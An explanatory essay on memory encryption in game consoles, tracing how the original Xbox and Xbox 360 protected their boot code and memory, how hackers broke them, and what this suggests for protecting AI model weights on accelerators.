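# Memory encryption in game consoles and what it suggests for AI accelerators

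## Memory encryption and the attacker who owns the machine

Memory encryption hardware encrypts data as it leaves the processor for DRAM, the working memory that holds running programs and their data, and decrypts it on return. Without this hardware, whatever the processor stores in DRAM crosses the circuit board in readable form, even on a machine with an encrypted disk. In their survey *Memory Encryption*, Henson and Taylor trace the first patents to 1979 and find that early work on encrypting whole memories aimed mainly to prevent software theft. That aim suited game consoles, and Microsoft put memory encryption into the Xbox 360, released in 2005.

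### Why the buyer counts as an attacker

Security on a personal computer normally protects the person who bought it, but on a console the buyer is the most likely attacker. Tony Chen of Microsoft made this point in a 2019 talk, which the firmware company 3mdeb wrote up in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). The owner may want to play copied games or cheat in online ones.

This matters so much to the maker for commercial reasons. "We sell the consoles at a loss," a Microsoft vice president testified in 2021, according to GeekWire's *Epic v Apple trial reveals Microsoft never made money off Xbox hardware*. Axios' *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial* (2021) reported a 2019 Microsoft analysis which estimated that Sony was losing 34% on hardware late in the life of the PlayStation 4, while Nintendo was earning a 6% margin on the Switch. These are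 a competitor's estimates, since none of the three companies publishes a breakdown.

Microsoft subsidised the Xbox and relied on game sales to recover the money. Princeton CITP's *Freeing the Xbox* (2006) distinguishes two motives that follow from this. Microsoft wanted to stop people running copied games, and it also wanted to stop them running legal software such as Linux, because someone could otherwise buy a subsidised computer and never buy a game for it. Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* adds that Microsoft tried to meet both aims with a single system that locked out everything it had not approved.

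The hardware subsidy may be shrinking. *A $1000 PlayStation 6 No Longer Sounds Crazy* (De Meo, 2026) reports that Sony told investors in 2026 that, as a principle, it does not intend to sell hardware at significant losses. TechRadar's *'Every price rise this generation has been a test'* describes consoles that now become more expensive as they age. A smaller subsidy weakens the case for keeping Linux out, but it does little to weaken the case for preventing piracy and cheating, since a maker that breaks even on the console still earns nothing from a copied game, and cheats still drive paying players away.

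According to 3mdeb, Microsoft considered protection sufficient if an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. This threshold makes sense only as a cost per console, because an attack that is expensive to develop may be cheap to repeat. An attack that, once found, works cheaply on every device of the same kind is called a class break. The first attacker may spend a lot of money, but later attackers pay only for a small part and some soldering. Prado's *Breaking the console* describes this pattern on the first PlayStation. The console checked discs for a special signal, which a small add-on microcontroller (a "modchip") could imitate, and dozens of modchip designs appeared within a year of the launch.

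Chen's team trusted only the processor chip. Its features were 28 nanometres across, too small to modify at a reasonable price, whereas an owner could replace or imitate any other part. The team therefore assumed that attackers had exposed every pin. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, lists flash memory, the hard drive "and even DRAM" as sources of data that the console cannot trust. Henson and Taylor found that most academic designs also trust only the processor chip. This assumption depends on attacks being too expensive, not impossible, because a laboratory can etch a chip open with acid and place probes on its internal wires.

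### One read, from processor to memory chip

When a game needs a number it stored earlier, the processor core first checks its cache, a small, fast memory on the same chip. If the number is not there, the request goes to the memory controller, the circuit at the chip's edge that operates the memory. The controller puts an address on one set of wires, and the memory chip returns a block of data, commonly 64 bytes, on another. With memory encryption, a unit in or beside the controller decrypts the block before it enters the cache. When a block is written from the cache back to memory, the unit encrypts it before it leaves the processor chip.

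The simplest attack is to attach a probe to the wires and record the signals. The difficulty depends a good deal on the number of wires. In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) describes obtaining the original Xbox's secret key by tapping a bus (a shared set of wires between chips). He decided against the memory bus because it had 128 data pins and needed four adapters at around $600 each. Another link on the same board had only ten signals. Huang concluded that high speed alone does not protect a bus, because cheap custom circuit boards and programmable chips gave students access to the necessary tools.

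In an interposer attack, the attacker places a small circuit between a memory module and its socket, where it can change the traffic as well as record it. If the memory is soldered to the board, the attacker has to lift the chip off first. DRAM keeps its data for several seconds without power, and longer when chilled, so an attacker can also freeze the chips, restart the machine with other software and read out the keys. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* credits Alex Halderman and colleagues with developing this "cold boot" attack in 2008.

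A malicious device can also read memory without touching the memory wires. It uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware such as a disk controller or network card read and write memory without going through the processor cores. Henson and Taylor expect memory encryption to defeat such attacks. That holds if the hardware decrypts only for the cores. If the encryption unit serves everything behind the memory controller, a rogue device also receives plaintext, and the designer needs a separate mechanism to limit which addresses each device may reach.

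In a glitching attack, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's voltage, clock or reset line so that the chip skips or corrupts an instruction, ideally the one that rejects unauthorised software. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the instruction is already decrypted and inside the processor when the fault occurs. Prado describes an early and crude case, in which makers of unlicensed Nintendo cartridges used a voltage spike to disable the console's lockout chip in the middle of its check.

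### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

People often group three protections under the term "encrypted memory", but a product can have confidentiality without the other two, integrity and freshness. Confidentiality means that someone who records the memory cannot learn what it holds. Integrity means that the processor detects altered memory. Freshness means that memory returns the latest value written.

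For confidentiality the usual tool is a block cipher such as AES, which turns 16 bytes of plaintext into 16 bytes of ciphertext under a secret key. Used alone it would turn equal blocks into equal ciphertext, and a stretch of blank memory would show up as a repeating pattern. Designers therefore vary the encryption by address. In one common form, the hardware derives a secret value T from the address and computes

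C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where P is the plaintext, C the ciphertext, E the cipher under its key, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or). The ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, so this costs no storage and no extra memory traffic. It does cost chip area, power and a delay on each read that misses the cache. Huang estimated that encrypting a bus could raise the power spent driving it more than tenfold, but that was for a link that sat idle over 90% of the time and would have carried random-looking data constantly. Memory encryption scrambles only the data that had to cross anyway, so its penalty should be much smaller.

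The scheme above is deterministic, so the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. If the value is a yes or a no, an observer who once learns which ciphertext means yes can read the value from then on.

Suppose a console lets its owner try a game for 60 minutes and stores the remaining minutes in encrypted memory as a number between 0 and 65,535. The ciphertexts in this example are invented.

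| Event | Ciphertext in memory | Number the processor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Trial begins; the owner records the ciphertext | 9C1E | 60 |
| Trial ends | 27B4 | 0 |
| Owner changes the last digit | 27B5 | 41,307 |
| Owner puts back the recorded ciphertext | 9C1E | 60 |

In the third row the owner has no key and cannot choose the result, because any change to the ciphertext produces an effectively random number. But only 61 of the 65,536 possible numbers are 60 or lower, so almost any change buys a longer trial. (A real cipher would scramble the other values in the same 16 bytes too, and the game might crash. The owner can try again.)

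Henson and Taylor observe that encryption makes it harder to inject code, because altered instructions decrypt to nonsense and the program probably stops. The argument is weaker for data, where nonsense may be good enough for an attacker, as with the trial counter. *Blinded Random Block Corruptions*, a TROOPERS conference talk abstract, describes a real attack of this type, in which a cloud administrator blindly corrupts encrypted memory to log in to a customer's virtual machine. In *Memory protection challenges*, Branco and Gueron likewise warn against relying on encryption alone.

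An integrity check detects blind changes to encrypted memory. When the processor writes a block, it computes an authentication tag, a short value that depends on a secret key, the address and the ciphertext. On each read, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. Elbaz and Champagne (2008) distinguish spoofing, which inserts arbitrary data, from splicing, which moves a valid block to another address. The check detects both because the tag depends on the address as well as the ciphertext.

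The best documented figures come from the memory encryption unit Intel built for SGX, its technology for running code in a protected part of memory. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the unit in detail. Each 64-byte block has a 56-bit tag, and tags take up an eighth as much space as the data. Reading a block also requires fetching its tag, so each read becomes at least two. In return, a blind guess at a tag has only a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance of succeeding, and a wrong guess halts the memory controller and forces a restart with new keys. Even if each attempt took only a millisecond, Gueron estimates that a successful forgery would take about two million years on average.

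The tag does not stop the attack in the last row of the table. If the owner recorded 9C1E together with its tag, the pair is still valid, and the processor accepts 60 minutes again. This attack is called replay, which means putting back ciphertext that was valid earlier so that it decrypts correctly to out-of-date data. Keysight (2025) describes how researchers used an interposer to replay ciphertext on servers whose memory encryption had no protection against it.

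To provide freshness, the hardware counts the writes to each block and includes the count in the tag. The console wrote 60 on the first write and 0 on the sixty-first, so if the owner puts back the 60, the check fails because its tag was made with count 1 and the current count is 61. There are far too many counts to store on the processor chip, and if they are stored in DRAM, the owner can put back the old count along with the old data.

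The standard answer is a tree of counters. In Gueron's design, eight counts share one tag, which also depends on a counter one level higher. Eight of those counters share a tag in the same way, and so on, with each level an eighth the size of the one below. For 96 MB of data, the counts take 12 MB and the levels above them take 1.5 MB, 192 KB and 24 KB. The top level fits into 4 KB on the processor chip, where the attacker cannot reach it. Every write advances a counter there, so if an attacker restores all the old values in DRAM, the check of the highest tag still fails. The hardware must also verify the existing counts before each write. Otherwise, an attacker could replace a neighbouring count with an old one, and the processor would compute a valid new tag for it.

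Protecting freshness adds the most overhead. Programs can use 96 MB of the 128 MB that SGX sets aside by default. A fully checked read fetches six blocks from DRAM instead of one, although a small cache of counts often cuts that to two. Gueron measured slowdowns of 2.2% to 14% on a Go-playing program, with an average of 5.5%. That program fitted entirely inside the protected region, and programs too large to fit can run several times slower.

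Once the counts exist, the cipher can use them too. SGX encrypts each block by combining it with AES output computed from the address and the count, so writing the same number twice gives different ciphertext. This method is dangerous without a tag, because flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. An owner who knew that the trial counter held 0 could set it to any number.

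### Memory on the board and memory in the package

Whether anyone can carry out these attacks depends partly on where the memory sits. GDDR is graphics memory in separate chips on the circuit board, connected to the processor by visible traces. Each chip has 32 data lines, and its solder joints and traces are large enough for a patient person to work on with a microscope and a fine soldering iron.

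HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. Each stack has at least 1,024 data lines, which run through a thin layer of silicon beneath the memory and the processor and are far too fine to solder to. (Engineers also call this layer an interposer, but it has nothing to do with the attack.) To tap the lines, an attacker must open the package, keep the chip working, and handle many times the number of signals that deterred Huang. HBM therefore makes an attack considerably harder, but it provides none of the three protections by itself. *Tamper Resistance* reports that in 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used acid etching and masking to expose a battery-powered security chip while it was live, and that even modestly equipped attackers now rent time on laboratory equipment.

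An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers fixed by training. An accelerator, the specialised processor that runs the model, has to keep the weights in its HBM or GDDR memory while it works. Anyone with physical control of the machine, whether a data-centre technician, a thief or a government, is in the same position as a console's owner, but the weights are worth far more than ten games.

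## The original Xbox: a secret key read from an unencrypted bus

Microsoft's first console, released in November 2001, did not encrypt its working memory. Its security depended on a 128-bit key hidden inside a chip, but the key crossed the circuit board unencrypted every time the console started. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, intercepted it there within three months of the launch.

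### From hidden boot code to signed games

The Xbox was close to an ordinary PC, with an Intel processor and two Nvidia chips, the northbridge and the southbridge. The northbridge contained the graphics processor and the memory controller. The southbridge connected slower parts such as the disk and a flash memory chip that held the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because an owner could replace or rewrite the flash chip, Microsoft put the processor's first instructions in a 512-byte boot ROM inside the southbridge. The southbridge presented this code to the processor in place of the last 512 bytes of flash.

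Start-up then went through four steps:

1. The boot code set up the hardware by following a list of commands stored in flash.
2. It decrypted a second program in flash, the bootloader, using a cipher named RC4, and compared a 32-bit value near the end of the result with a constant.
3. The bootloader decrypted, decompressed and verified the kernel.
4. The kernel ran a game only if it came on the right kind of disc with a valid digital signature from Microsoft.

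The last step needed no secret in the console. Microsoft signed games with a private key it kept to itself, and the console checked them with a public key, which cannot produce signatures. Step 2 did need a secret, because RC4 uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Steil explains that a signature check would not fit into 512 bytes and that a larger ROM in the southbridge was expensive. RC4 took about 150 bytes.

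Microsoft also chose where to put the boot code based on cost. Putting it inside the processor would have kept the key off any visible wire, but Microsoft wanted a cheap standard processor. Huang, in *Hacking the Xbox*, estimates that the production masks for a custom version would have cost about a quarter of a million dollars, in addition to the engineering. Microsoft instead put the boot code in the southbridge, which was already a custom chip. The key then had to travel over a fast link called HyperTransport to the northbridge, and from there to the processor. Steil cites a former Microsoft employee who confirmed that the developers thought nobody could tap HyperTransport.

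Every console had the same key because the boot code was part of the southbridge's circuit pattern, which the factory reproduced on each chip. Giving each console its own key would have required writable storage in the southbridge and a separately encrypted flash image for every machine.

### How Huang read the key

Huang first removed the flash chip and read its contents. The last 512 bytes looked like boot code and included a decryption routine, but applying the routine to the rest of the flash produced garbage. When he erased those 512 bytes, the console still started, so the processor had to be getting its first instructions from somewhere else. Huang thought the useless code was a deliberate decoy. Steil's explanation is that Microsoft's build tools had included an old version of the boot code by accident.

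There were several ways to get at the real code, but most looked unpromising. *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*, written at the time, puts the price of having a specialist firm read the chip under a microscope at around $10,000. Microsoft had disabled the processor's debugging port by connecting one of its pins to ground underneath the processor. The processor's own bus had about a hundred signals to tap.

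Besides the number of pins, Huang had another reason to leave the memory bus alone. The processor could read the boot code straight into its cache and never write the key to memory. Memory encryption alone would therefore not have stopped the attack that followed.

The HyperTransport link had ten signals in each direction, each on a pair of wires. The wires ran side by side at even spacing, and some were labelled on the board. The link carried eight bits at a time on both edges of a 200 MHz clock, which gave 400 million bytes per second. A commercial analyser for the link cost over $25,000 and worked only with boards designed to accept it.

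Huang instead designed a small circuit board, for $33, with copper traces at the same spacing as the console's. He sanded the protective coating off the console's traces, glued his board on at an angle with epoxy, and soldered the traces together under a microscope. A converter chip passed the signals to a board he had built for his thesis, which held an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The FPGA's rated speed was too low for the link, so he overclocked it, placed the most time-critical circuits by hand, and spread the incoming data over four parallel paths that each ran at a quarter of the rate.

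The recording contained data but no addresses, so Huang could not tell which bytes were the key. He wrote a program that tried to decrypt the flash image using every run of 16 bytes as an RC4 key. With a wrong key, all byte values in the output are about equally common, whereas program code uses some values far more than others. The program reported one candidate that stood out, and its output was valid code.

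The work took three weeks of spare time, including five days of waiting for the circuit board, and Huang gives the cost as around $50 per board. That somewhat understates what the attack required, because it leaves out the FPGA board he already owned. Steil also points to MIT's laboratories and Huang's expertise. Huang had the key in February 2002 and published his paper at the end of May, after months of legal negotiation.

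### What the key allowed

Anyone with the key could write a new bootloader, encrypt it, and have any Xbox then on sale accept it. A modified bootloader patched the kernel after decrypting it, and the patched kernel accepted copied discs and unsigned programs, so nobody had to break the signatures on games.

Installing the new code was easy because finished consoles could still start from an external memory chip, which is how Microsoft's factory had programmed their blank flash chips. According to Steil, the first modchips needed 31 soldered wires and later ones only nine. Some companies then sold versions with spring-loaded pins that needed no soldering.

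The check in step 2 gave almost no protection, because it covered only four bytes near the end and RC4 lets an attacker change the others without affecting them. RC4 uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bytes and combines each with one byte of data by exclusive or. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext therefore flips only that bit of the plaintext, a weakness SGX's cipher would share without its tag. On Intel processors, the byte 74 (in hexadecimal) means "jump if equal" and EB means "jump always". An attacker who knows that a ciphertext byte decrypts to 74 can combine it with 9F, without the key, so that it decrypts to EB. This can make a security test always take the branch the attacker wants.

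Such a check can work only if each byte affects the decryption of all later ones. The old boot code left in flash used such a cipher, a modified RC4 according to Huang's decompilation (Steil calls it RC5). Microsoft apparently switched to standard RC4 and kept the check. The error was easy to miss. In his August 2002 conference slides, Huang still wrote that a change to the ciphertext would corrupt everything after it.

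The set-up commands in step 1 had neither encryption nor any check, and a hacker known as Visor found two uses for them. The first was to start the console normally, swap the commands in flash, and reset the processor without cutting the power. The new commands then copied the decrypted kernel out of main memory. (Memory encryption with a new key at each reset would have defeated this.)

The second gave the owner control without any key. When the check in step 2 failed, the boot code switched off its own ROM with the last instruction in the address space, and the designers expected the processor to halt there. AMD processors, which Microsoft's early development machines used, do halt. The Intel processor in the finished console continued from address zero, where the set-up commands could already have placed a jump to the owner's code. To trigger this, the owner only had to supply a bootloader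 that failed the check.

### A new key and a weak hash

Microsoft had Nvidia make a new southbridge, and consoles containing it began to appear in August 2002 with a new RC4 key and a real integrity check. *Use of hashing in a secure boot loader* (Morais, Lange and colleagues, 2005), a patent that Microsoft filed twelve days after the date on Huang's paper, describes the design. The boot code hashes a fixed program of about 11 KB in flash and compares the result, a short fingerprint, with a value stored in the southbridge. That program contains Microsoft's public key and uses it to verify a signature covering the rest of the flash. With a sound hash, an owner who knew every byte in the console would still be unable to produce a flash image that it accepted.

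The patent gives SHA-1, a standard hash function of the time, as the preferred choice. But the boot ROM was still 512 bytes, and Microsoft used a hash that fitted, built from TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier and David Wagner had shown in 1996 that every TEA key has three others that give identical results. A hash built this way uses the data as the key, so different data can have the same hash. In the Xbox, flipping the top bit of both words in a neighbouring pair of 32-bit words left the hash unchanged.

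The first instruction of the 11 KB program was a jump, and Andy Green of the Xbox Linux Project noticed that flipping the top bit moved its target by 8 MB, out of flash and into ordinary memory. The set-up commands, which the console still ran unchecked, could write a second jump there, to the owner's own code. According to Huang, the hackers needed three days.

The Xbox Linux Project also recovered the new key, within days of getting the new machines, according to Steil, by connecting one processor pin to ground. Grounding this pin, a leftover from 1980s PCs, forces one bit of every address to zero. The processor therefore started 1 MB below its normal address, in flash that the owner could rewrite, while the boot ROM remained switched on and readable.

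These fixes were expensive, and Microsoft never revised the southbridge again. Nvidia's chief executive attributed $7 million of the company's second-quarter write-offs to the Xbox, according to Game Developer's *Nvidia Posts Smaller Q2 Profit* (2002). The Register's *Nvidia takes Xbox write-off hit* (2002) interpreted this as a sign of weak console sales. But an Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in Andrew Huang's book, blamed stock that became obsolete when Microsoft changed its security code "by way of the MIT hacker".

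A better hash would still have covered only the contents of flash, so an attacker could have changed data as it crossed the HyperTransport link. Huang proposed a circuit that would briefly overpower the link's signals and alter the target of the processor's first jump, before any check had run. His book lists this among the attacks that nobody had yet tried.

Main memory is the other weak point, because the console verifies code only once, when it loads, and then runs it from plaintext memory. Huang's slides sketch an early interposer attack, a "Snoop-RAM" that returns genuine code during the check and altered code the rest of the time. Moving the boot code into the processor makes it extremely difficult to read the key from the bus, but it doesn't prevent the Snoop-RAM attack. Preventing that requires protecting the memory itself.

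### How much protection speed gave

Huang's account supports his conclusion that speed alone does not protect a bus, but this bus was also slower than he had expected. In his log, he reports measuring a 200 MHz clock instead of the 400 MHz he expected, and concluding "that's so slow, it's almost DC!" The advertised bandwidth had counted both directions.

Speed did make the work somewhat harder, and he describes calibrating the signal delays as the hardest part of building the recorder. But he had rejected the processor bus, which ran at only 133 MHz, mainly because it had so many wires. The number of connections and how easily he could reach them mattered more than the clock rate. A similar claim that access is difficult is now used to justify leaving on-package HBM unencrypted, and that claim has a firmer basis.

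This kind of attack also gets easier over time. When Huang was working, FPGAs fast enough for the link had only just come out and were scarce and expensive. By the time his book appeared in 2003, a basic one cost well under $100.

RET2's *jtag hacking the original xbox 2023* (2023) describes an attack through the debugging port that Huang had rejected as too expensive. The researcher, who works mainly on software, removed the processor and soldered a custom board carrying 150 signals between it and the console. Five such boards cost $40 with shipping. Debuggers for this processor originally sold for $9,000 or more, but in 2023 they rarely sold for over $75. The researcher read the same 512 bytes through the port. The attack had taken two decades to become cheap, and by then it was no threat to Microsoft's business. A console maker could reasonably ignore such an attack, but the owner of a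 secret that has to last for decades could not.

Microsoft designers Morais and colleagues wrote in 2002 that boot code would be even harder to reach inside the processor. For the Xbox 360, Microsoft moved the security hardware into the processor chip.

### One secret in every console

Huang noted in the slides that "one key extraction applies to all boxes," which makes this a class break. Huang spent three weeks on the first console, but every later one only required copying 16 bytes. If each console had had its own key, every owner would have needed to solder a tap to their own board or pay someone to do it. Sharing a public key across consoles does no harm, because knowing it does not help anyone sign software.

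Separate keys protect only against the theft of a key, however. Visor's jump from address zero worked on every Xbox and used no secret. Later attacks did not require opening the case. Some games mishandled an overlong player name in a saved file, and since all games ran with full privileges, a modified save on a USB stick could take over the machine. Microsoft could correct some of its software errors through updates, but not the boot ROM, and the southbridges it was still using in 2005 contained Visor's flaw.

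## The Xbox 360: encrypted code, unencrypted graphics data

Microsoft released the Xbox 360, its second console, in November 2005. IBM designed the processor to Microsoft's requirements, so Microsoft could now put the boot ROM inside that chip. The chip also contained fuses holding a key unique to each console, a random number generator, and a unit that encrypted data on its way to DRAM. Games no longer ran with full privileges. A small hypervisor, the most privileged layer of software, controlled what the operating system and the games could do with memory.

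Steil and Domke (2007) called the Xbox 360's security system probably the most sophisticated of any console to date, even though their talk, *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard*, was about how hackers had got past it.

### Three paths to the same memory

The Xbox 360's processor and graphics chip share 512 MB of DRAM. Addressing 512 MB takes only 29 bits, but the processor's addresses are 64 bits long, so Microsoft used some of the spare upper bits to select how the hardware treats each access. The same stored bytes therefore appear at several addresses with different security properties, as *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) explained when it published the first attack.

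The processor had three such paths to memory. Miceli (2025), in *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, describes what used each of them:

| Path | Encrypted | Integrity check | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | No | No | Game and kernel data, including everything the graphics chip uses |
| Encrypted | Yes | No | Kernel and game code, and a few security records such as lists of revoked certificates |
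| Protected | Yes | Yes | The hypervisor's own code and data |

The address a program uses determines the path, and the bytes in DRAM stay the same either way. If the kernel reads a page of game code through the encrypted path, the processor decrypts it into instructions, but if the kernel reads the same page through the unprotected path, it gets ciphertext. Hackers noticed the difference early on. Free60's *Hypervisor (old notes)*, from a wiki kept by people who wanted to run their own software on the console, records 256 KB of random-looking data at the bottom of memory and suggests, correctly, that this was the hypervisor.

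The hypervisor required all executable code to be encrypted and read-only, and it stopped the processor from executing anything in the areas where programs keep their data. On the first Xbox, an overlong name in a saved game could cause an overflow that let owners run their own code. Domke (2008) told an audience of programmers in *Where Hacking Meets Demoscene* that such an overflow did not help at all on the Xbox 360. An attacker could still crash a game or make it behave incorrectly, but could not load new instructions.

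### What went into the encryption

Three values determined the ciphertext besides the data itself. If E stands for whatever combination the hardware uses, then

C = E(K, a, w, P)

where P is the plaintext and C the ciphertext. K is a key that the processor creates at each start, with a separate one for each of the two encrypting paths. The address a identifies a cache line, the 128-byte unit in which this processor moves data to and from memory. The last input, w, is the whitening value, a 10-bit number that the hypervisor assigns to each 64 KB page.

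Because the address is an input to the encryption, ciphertext copied to another address decrypts to garbage. The separate keys likewise prevent an attacker from moving ciphertext between the encrypted and protected paths, and a restart makes all earlier ciphertext useless.

Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, by the hacker GliGli, identifies the cipher as AES with a 128-bit key and lists the sources of randomness used at each start, including a hash of the console's fuses, a running clock counter and the hardware random number generator. On older consoles, an owner could disable that generator electronically, so the boot code counted the 1 bits in its output and waited for a value that looked random enough.

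GliGli thought the integrity check was a Toeplitz hash, whereas Miceli calls it a CRC checksum. A plain CRC uses no secret, so it would be the weaker of the two, but none of the four attacks described below involved forging an integrity value.

Without the whitening value, loading the same program twice at the same address would produce the same ciphertext, because the key stays the same until the next restart. The hypervisor therefore kept a table with a whitening value for each page. Each value started at zero and increased by one each time the hypervisor allocated the page for encrypted use. After 1,024 allocations of a page, the hypervisor had used every 10-bit number once. It then set a flag and picked a random number for each later allocation.

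This substitute for freshness took little memory. An entry fits in two bytes, so a table covering all 512 MB needs 16 KB, whereas SGX's write counts take 12 MB for 96 MB of data.

The saving has two drawbacks. There are only 1,024 possible values, so a page that the console allocates often enough will reuse one. The value also changes only when the hypervisor allocates the page. Between allocations the encryption is deterministic, so the owner in the earlier example could still have restored the 60-minute trial.

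Microsoft's programmers seem to have understood this. Miceli found that the hypervisor wrote to encrypted memory but almost never relied on data it read back. It used the protected path for data it did rely on.

### Why the graphics data stayed unencrypted

The keys and the encryption unit were in the processor. The graphics chip was separate and contained the memory controller, so the processor's traffic passed through it on the way to DRAM. The graphics chip, the southbridge and the audio hardware could not decrypt anything, so whatever they had to read, such as textures, the shapes of objects or sound, had to be in plaintext.

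To encrypt graphics data too, Microsoft would have needed another encryption unit in the graphics chip, fast enough for graphics, and a safe way to send it the keys. Attackers had read the first Xbox's key from a link between two chips. Microsoft did not encrypt graphics memory until much later, in the Xbox Series X.

The system kept all data, not just graphics, in plaintext by default, because a game might pass any block of ordinary data to a device. The unencrypted data included stacks, where programs record which instruction to return to, and the saved state of paused threads. But Microsoft offered developers three system calls for putting data into encrypted memory. Miceli could not think of any game data that would justify them and does not know whether any game used them, but they became central to the 2025 attack.

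Devices could write to memory as well as read it. The graphics chip's memory export feature let shaders, the small programs that calculate how a scene looks, store results in memory for a later drawing step. These writes could go anywhere in DRAM, including to pages the processor treated as read-only. Bytes written over encrypted code decrypted to garbage, but the processor used any new value written over plaintext data.

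### The hypervisor flaw of 2006

The first attack exploited a mistake that Microsoft introduced in a system update on 31 October 2006. Programs request a service from the hypervisor through a system call, whose number selects an entry in a table of addresses. The hypervisor has to reject numbers beyond the end of the table. In this version, it compared only the lower 32 bits of the number with the limit but used all 64 bits to find the entry. Miceli suspects the compiler caused the error.

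The published attack used a number whose lower half was 70, under the limit of 97, and whose upper half was 20000000 in hexadecimal. To find the entry, the hypervisor multiplied the whole number by four, because each entry was four bytes. This moved the single 1 bit in the upper half two places to the left, into the highest bit of the address.

The hypervisor's normal addresses leave that bit at zero, and the processor adds an offset that selects the protected path. With the bit set, the processor skipped the offset, so the hypervisor read its table through the unprotected path, where the attacker had already written a false entry.

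That entry pointed to two instructions in the genuine hypervisor that jump to the address in a certain register. The attacker's code was at that address, in unencrypted memory. The processor would not have run that code for a game, but in hypervisor mode it could execute any memory, encrypted or not.

An owner still had to make the call with those exact register values, and the console ran only signed programs. The game *King Kong* made this possible because its executable was signed but its shaders were not. A modified shader could use memory export to overwrite the saved state of the idle thread, which runs when the processor has nothing else to do. When the kernel next switched to that thread, it loaded a false stack pointer, filled every register with the attacker's values from the false stack, and resumed execution at a genuine system call instruction.

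The owner also needed a copy of the disc with the altered shader and a drive that would accept it. According to Free60's *Run Code*, people changed the drive's firmware so that it reported any disc as a game, or swapped discs after the drive had approved the original.

The attacker bypassed memory encryption without learning a key or changing any ciphertext, because the shader, the thread's saved state, the false table entry and the new code were all in plaintext memory. Encrypting all of memory would not have stopped the attack if the graphics chip had used the same key as the processor, because the chip's writes would have decrypted correctly. A separate key for graphics would have stopped it, and so would a limit on which addresses the graphics chip could write to.

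Microsoft released a fix on 9 January 2007, six days after receiving the details and 70 days after introducing the flaw. A spokesperson, quoted in HITBSecNews' *Hackers crack Xbox 360 security* (2007), said that the problem could only let someone with physical access to the console change its configuration, though every owner has such access.

Huang was kinder in a blog post with the same title as the advisory, *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*. He wrote that the flaw did not diminish the architects' achievement and that they had executed their design almost flawlessly.

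### An old kernel and a DMA write

Fixing the flaw protected only consoles that could not go back to the old software, because the flawed kernel still carried a valid signature from Microsoft. Reinstalling that kernel was in effect a replay attack on software, and Microsoft defended against it with a form of counter. Each important update burned a fuse inside the processor, and the boot code would not run a kernel built for fewer burned fuses than the processor had. Some owners removed a resistor from the circuit board so that the update could not burn the fuse.

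In 2009 hackers found a way to bypass the fuses. Microsoft's factories needed a flash image that would start on any console, including one that did not yet have a key, so the boot code skipped the check that tied the software to one machine if certain data in the flash was all zeros. This was harmless in early versions, which ignored updates in this mode and started the original 2005 kernel, which did not have the flaw. A later version of the boot code applied updates in this mode too, so an owner could start the flawed 2006 kernel on a fully updated machine.

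To build such an image, the hackers needed a decrypted copy of one of the boot programs, and its encryption depended on the console's own key. They obtained one machine's key through a timing attack. The boot code compared two hashes byte by byte and stopped at the first difference, so a longer comparison meant more bytes were correct. This let an attacker guess one byte at a time, which takes at most 4,096 guesses for a 16-byte value, compared with 2¹²⁸ possible values.

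Microsoft replaced the comparison in the next version, and the hackers could no longer recover keys from consoles that ran it. But they could still read the stage before the encrypted program, and that stage contained the hash the program had to match. Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* describes how they took the previous version of the program, guessed which changes Microsoft had made, and reproduced the new one exactly.

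*King Kong* could not run in the factory mode, so the attack needed another way to write to memory. It used the flash controller, which could copy data into DRAM by DMA. Each flash page had 512 bytes of content and 16 bytes for error correction, and the controller could send the two parts to different addresses. Two destinations were enough for the attack. The 512 bytes carried the false thread state and the owner's code, and the 16 bytes carried the false table entry.

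The hackers needed two components to start this copy at the right moment and with the right addresses. A small controller in the southbridge, which handled the power button and the fans, could start the copy but not set the addresses. The graphics chip's debugging port could set them, but the boot code disabled that port before the kernel ran. The hackers therefore set the addresses early through the port and changed the controller's firmware to start the copy later, when the kernel requested the time. Installing this took three solder connections and a rewritten flash chip, and the console started the owner's software in under five seconds.

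The hack again bypassed memory encryption through the same flaw. Free60 notes that the console never wrote executable code to DRAM unencrypted, even during startup, but the DMA write did not touch any of the encrypted code. The hack worked on all existing hardware versions until Microsoft blocked it with an update in the summer of 2009.

### The reset glitch

The next attack, GliGli's, required no flaw in the hypervisor. Hackaday's *Run unsigned code on any Xbox* reported it in August 2011. The attack worked even on the slimmer model Microsoft introduced in 2010, which the DMA attack could not compromise.

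At each stage of startup, the processor computes a hash of the next program and compares it with a stored value. GliGli found that a very short pulse on the reset line made the processor execute some instructions incorrectly instead of restarting it. A pulse during the comparison often made mismatched hashes pass the check. The owner could then put a modified boot program in flash and have the console run it.

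Hitting the right moment on a fast chip was difficult, so the attackers slowed the chip down. On the older consoles, one signal on the circuit board reduced the processor's speed by a factor of 128. A small programmable logic chip counted clock ticks from the start of the comparison and sent a 100-nanosecond pulse, usually about 62% of the way through. The attackers could not find that signal on the slim model, so they reprogrammed the clock chip, which slowed the processor by a factor of only about three, and used a 20-nanosecond pulse.

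About one attempt in four worked, so the modified console restarted until an attempt succeeded. This took no more than ten attempts 94% of the time. The older consoles usually started within 30 seconds, while the slim ones could take a few minutes.

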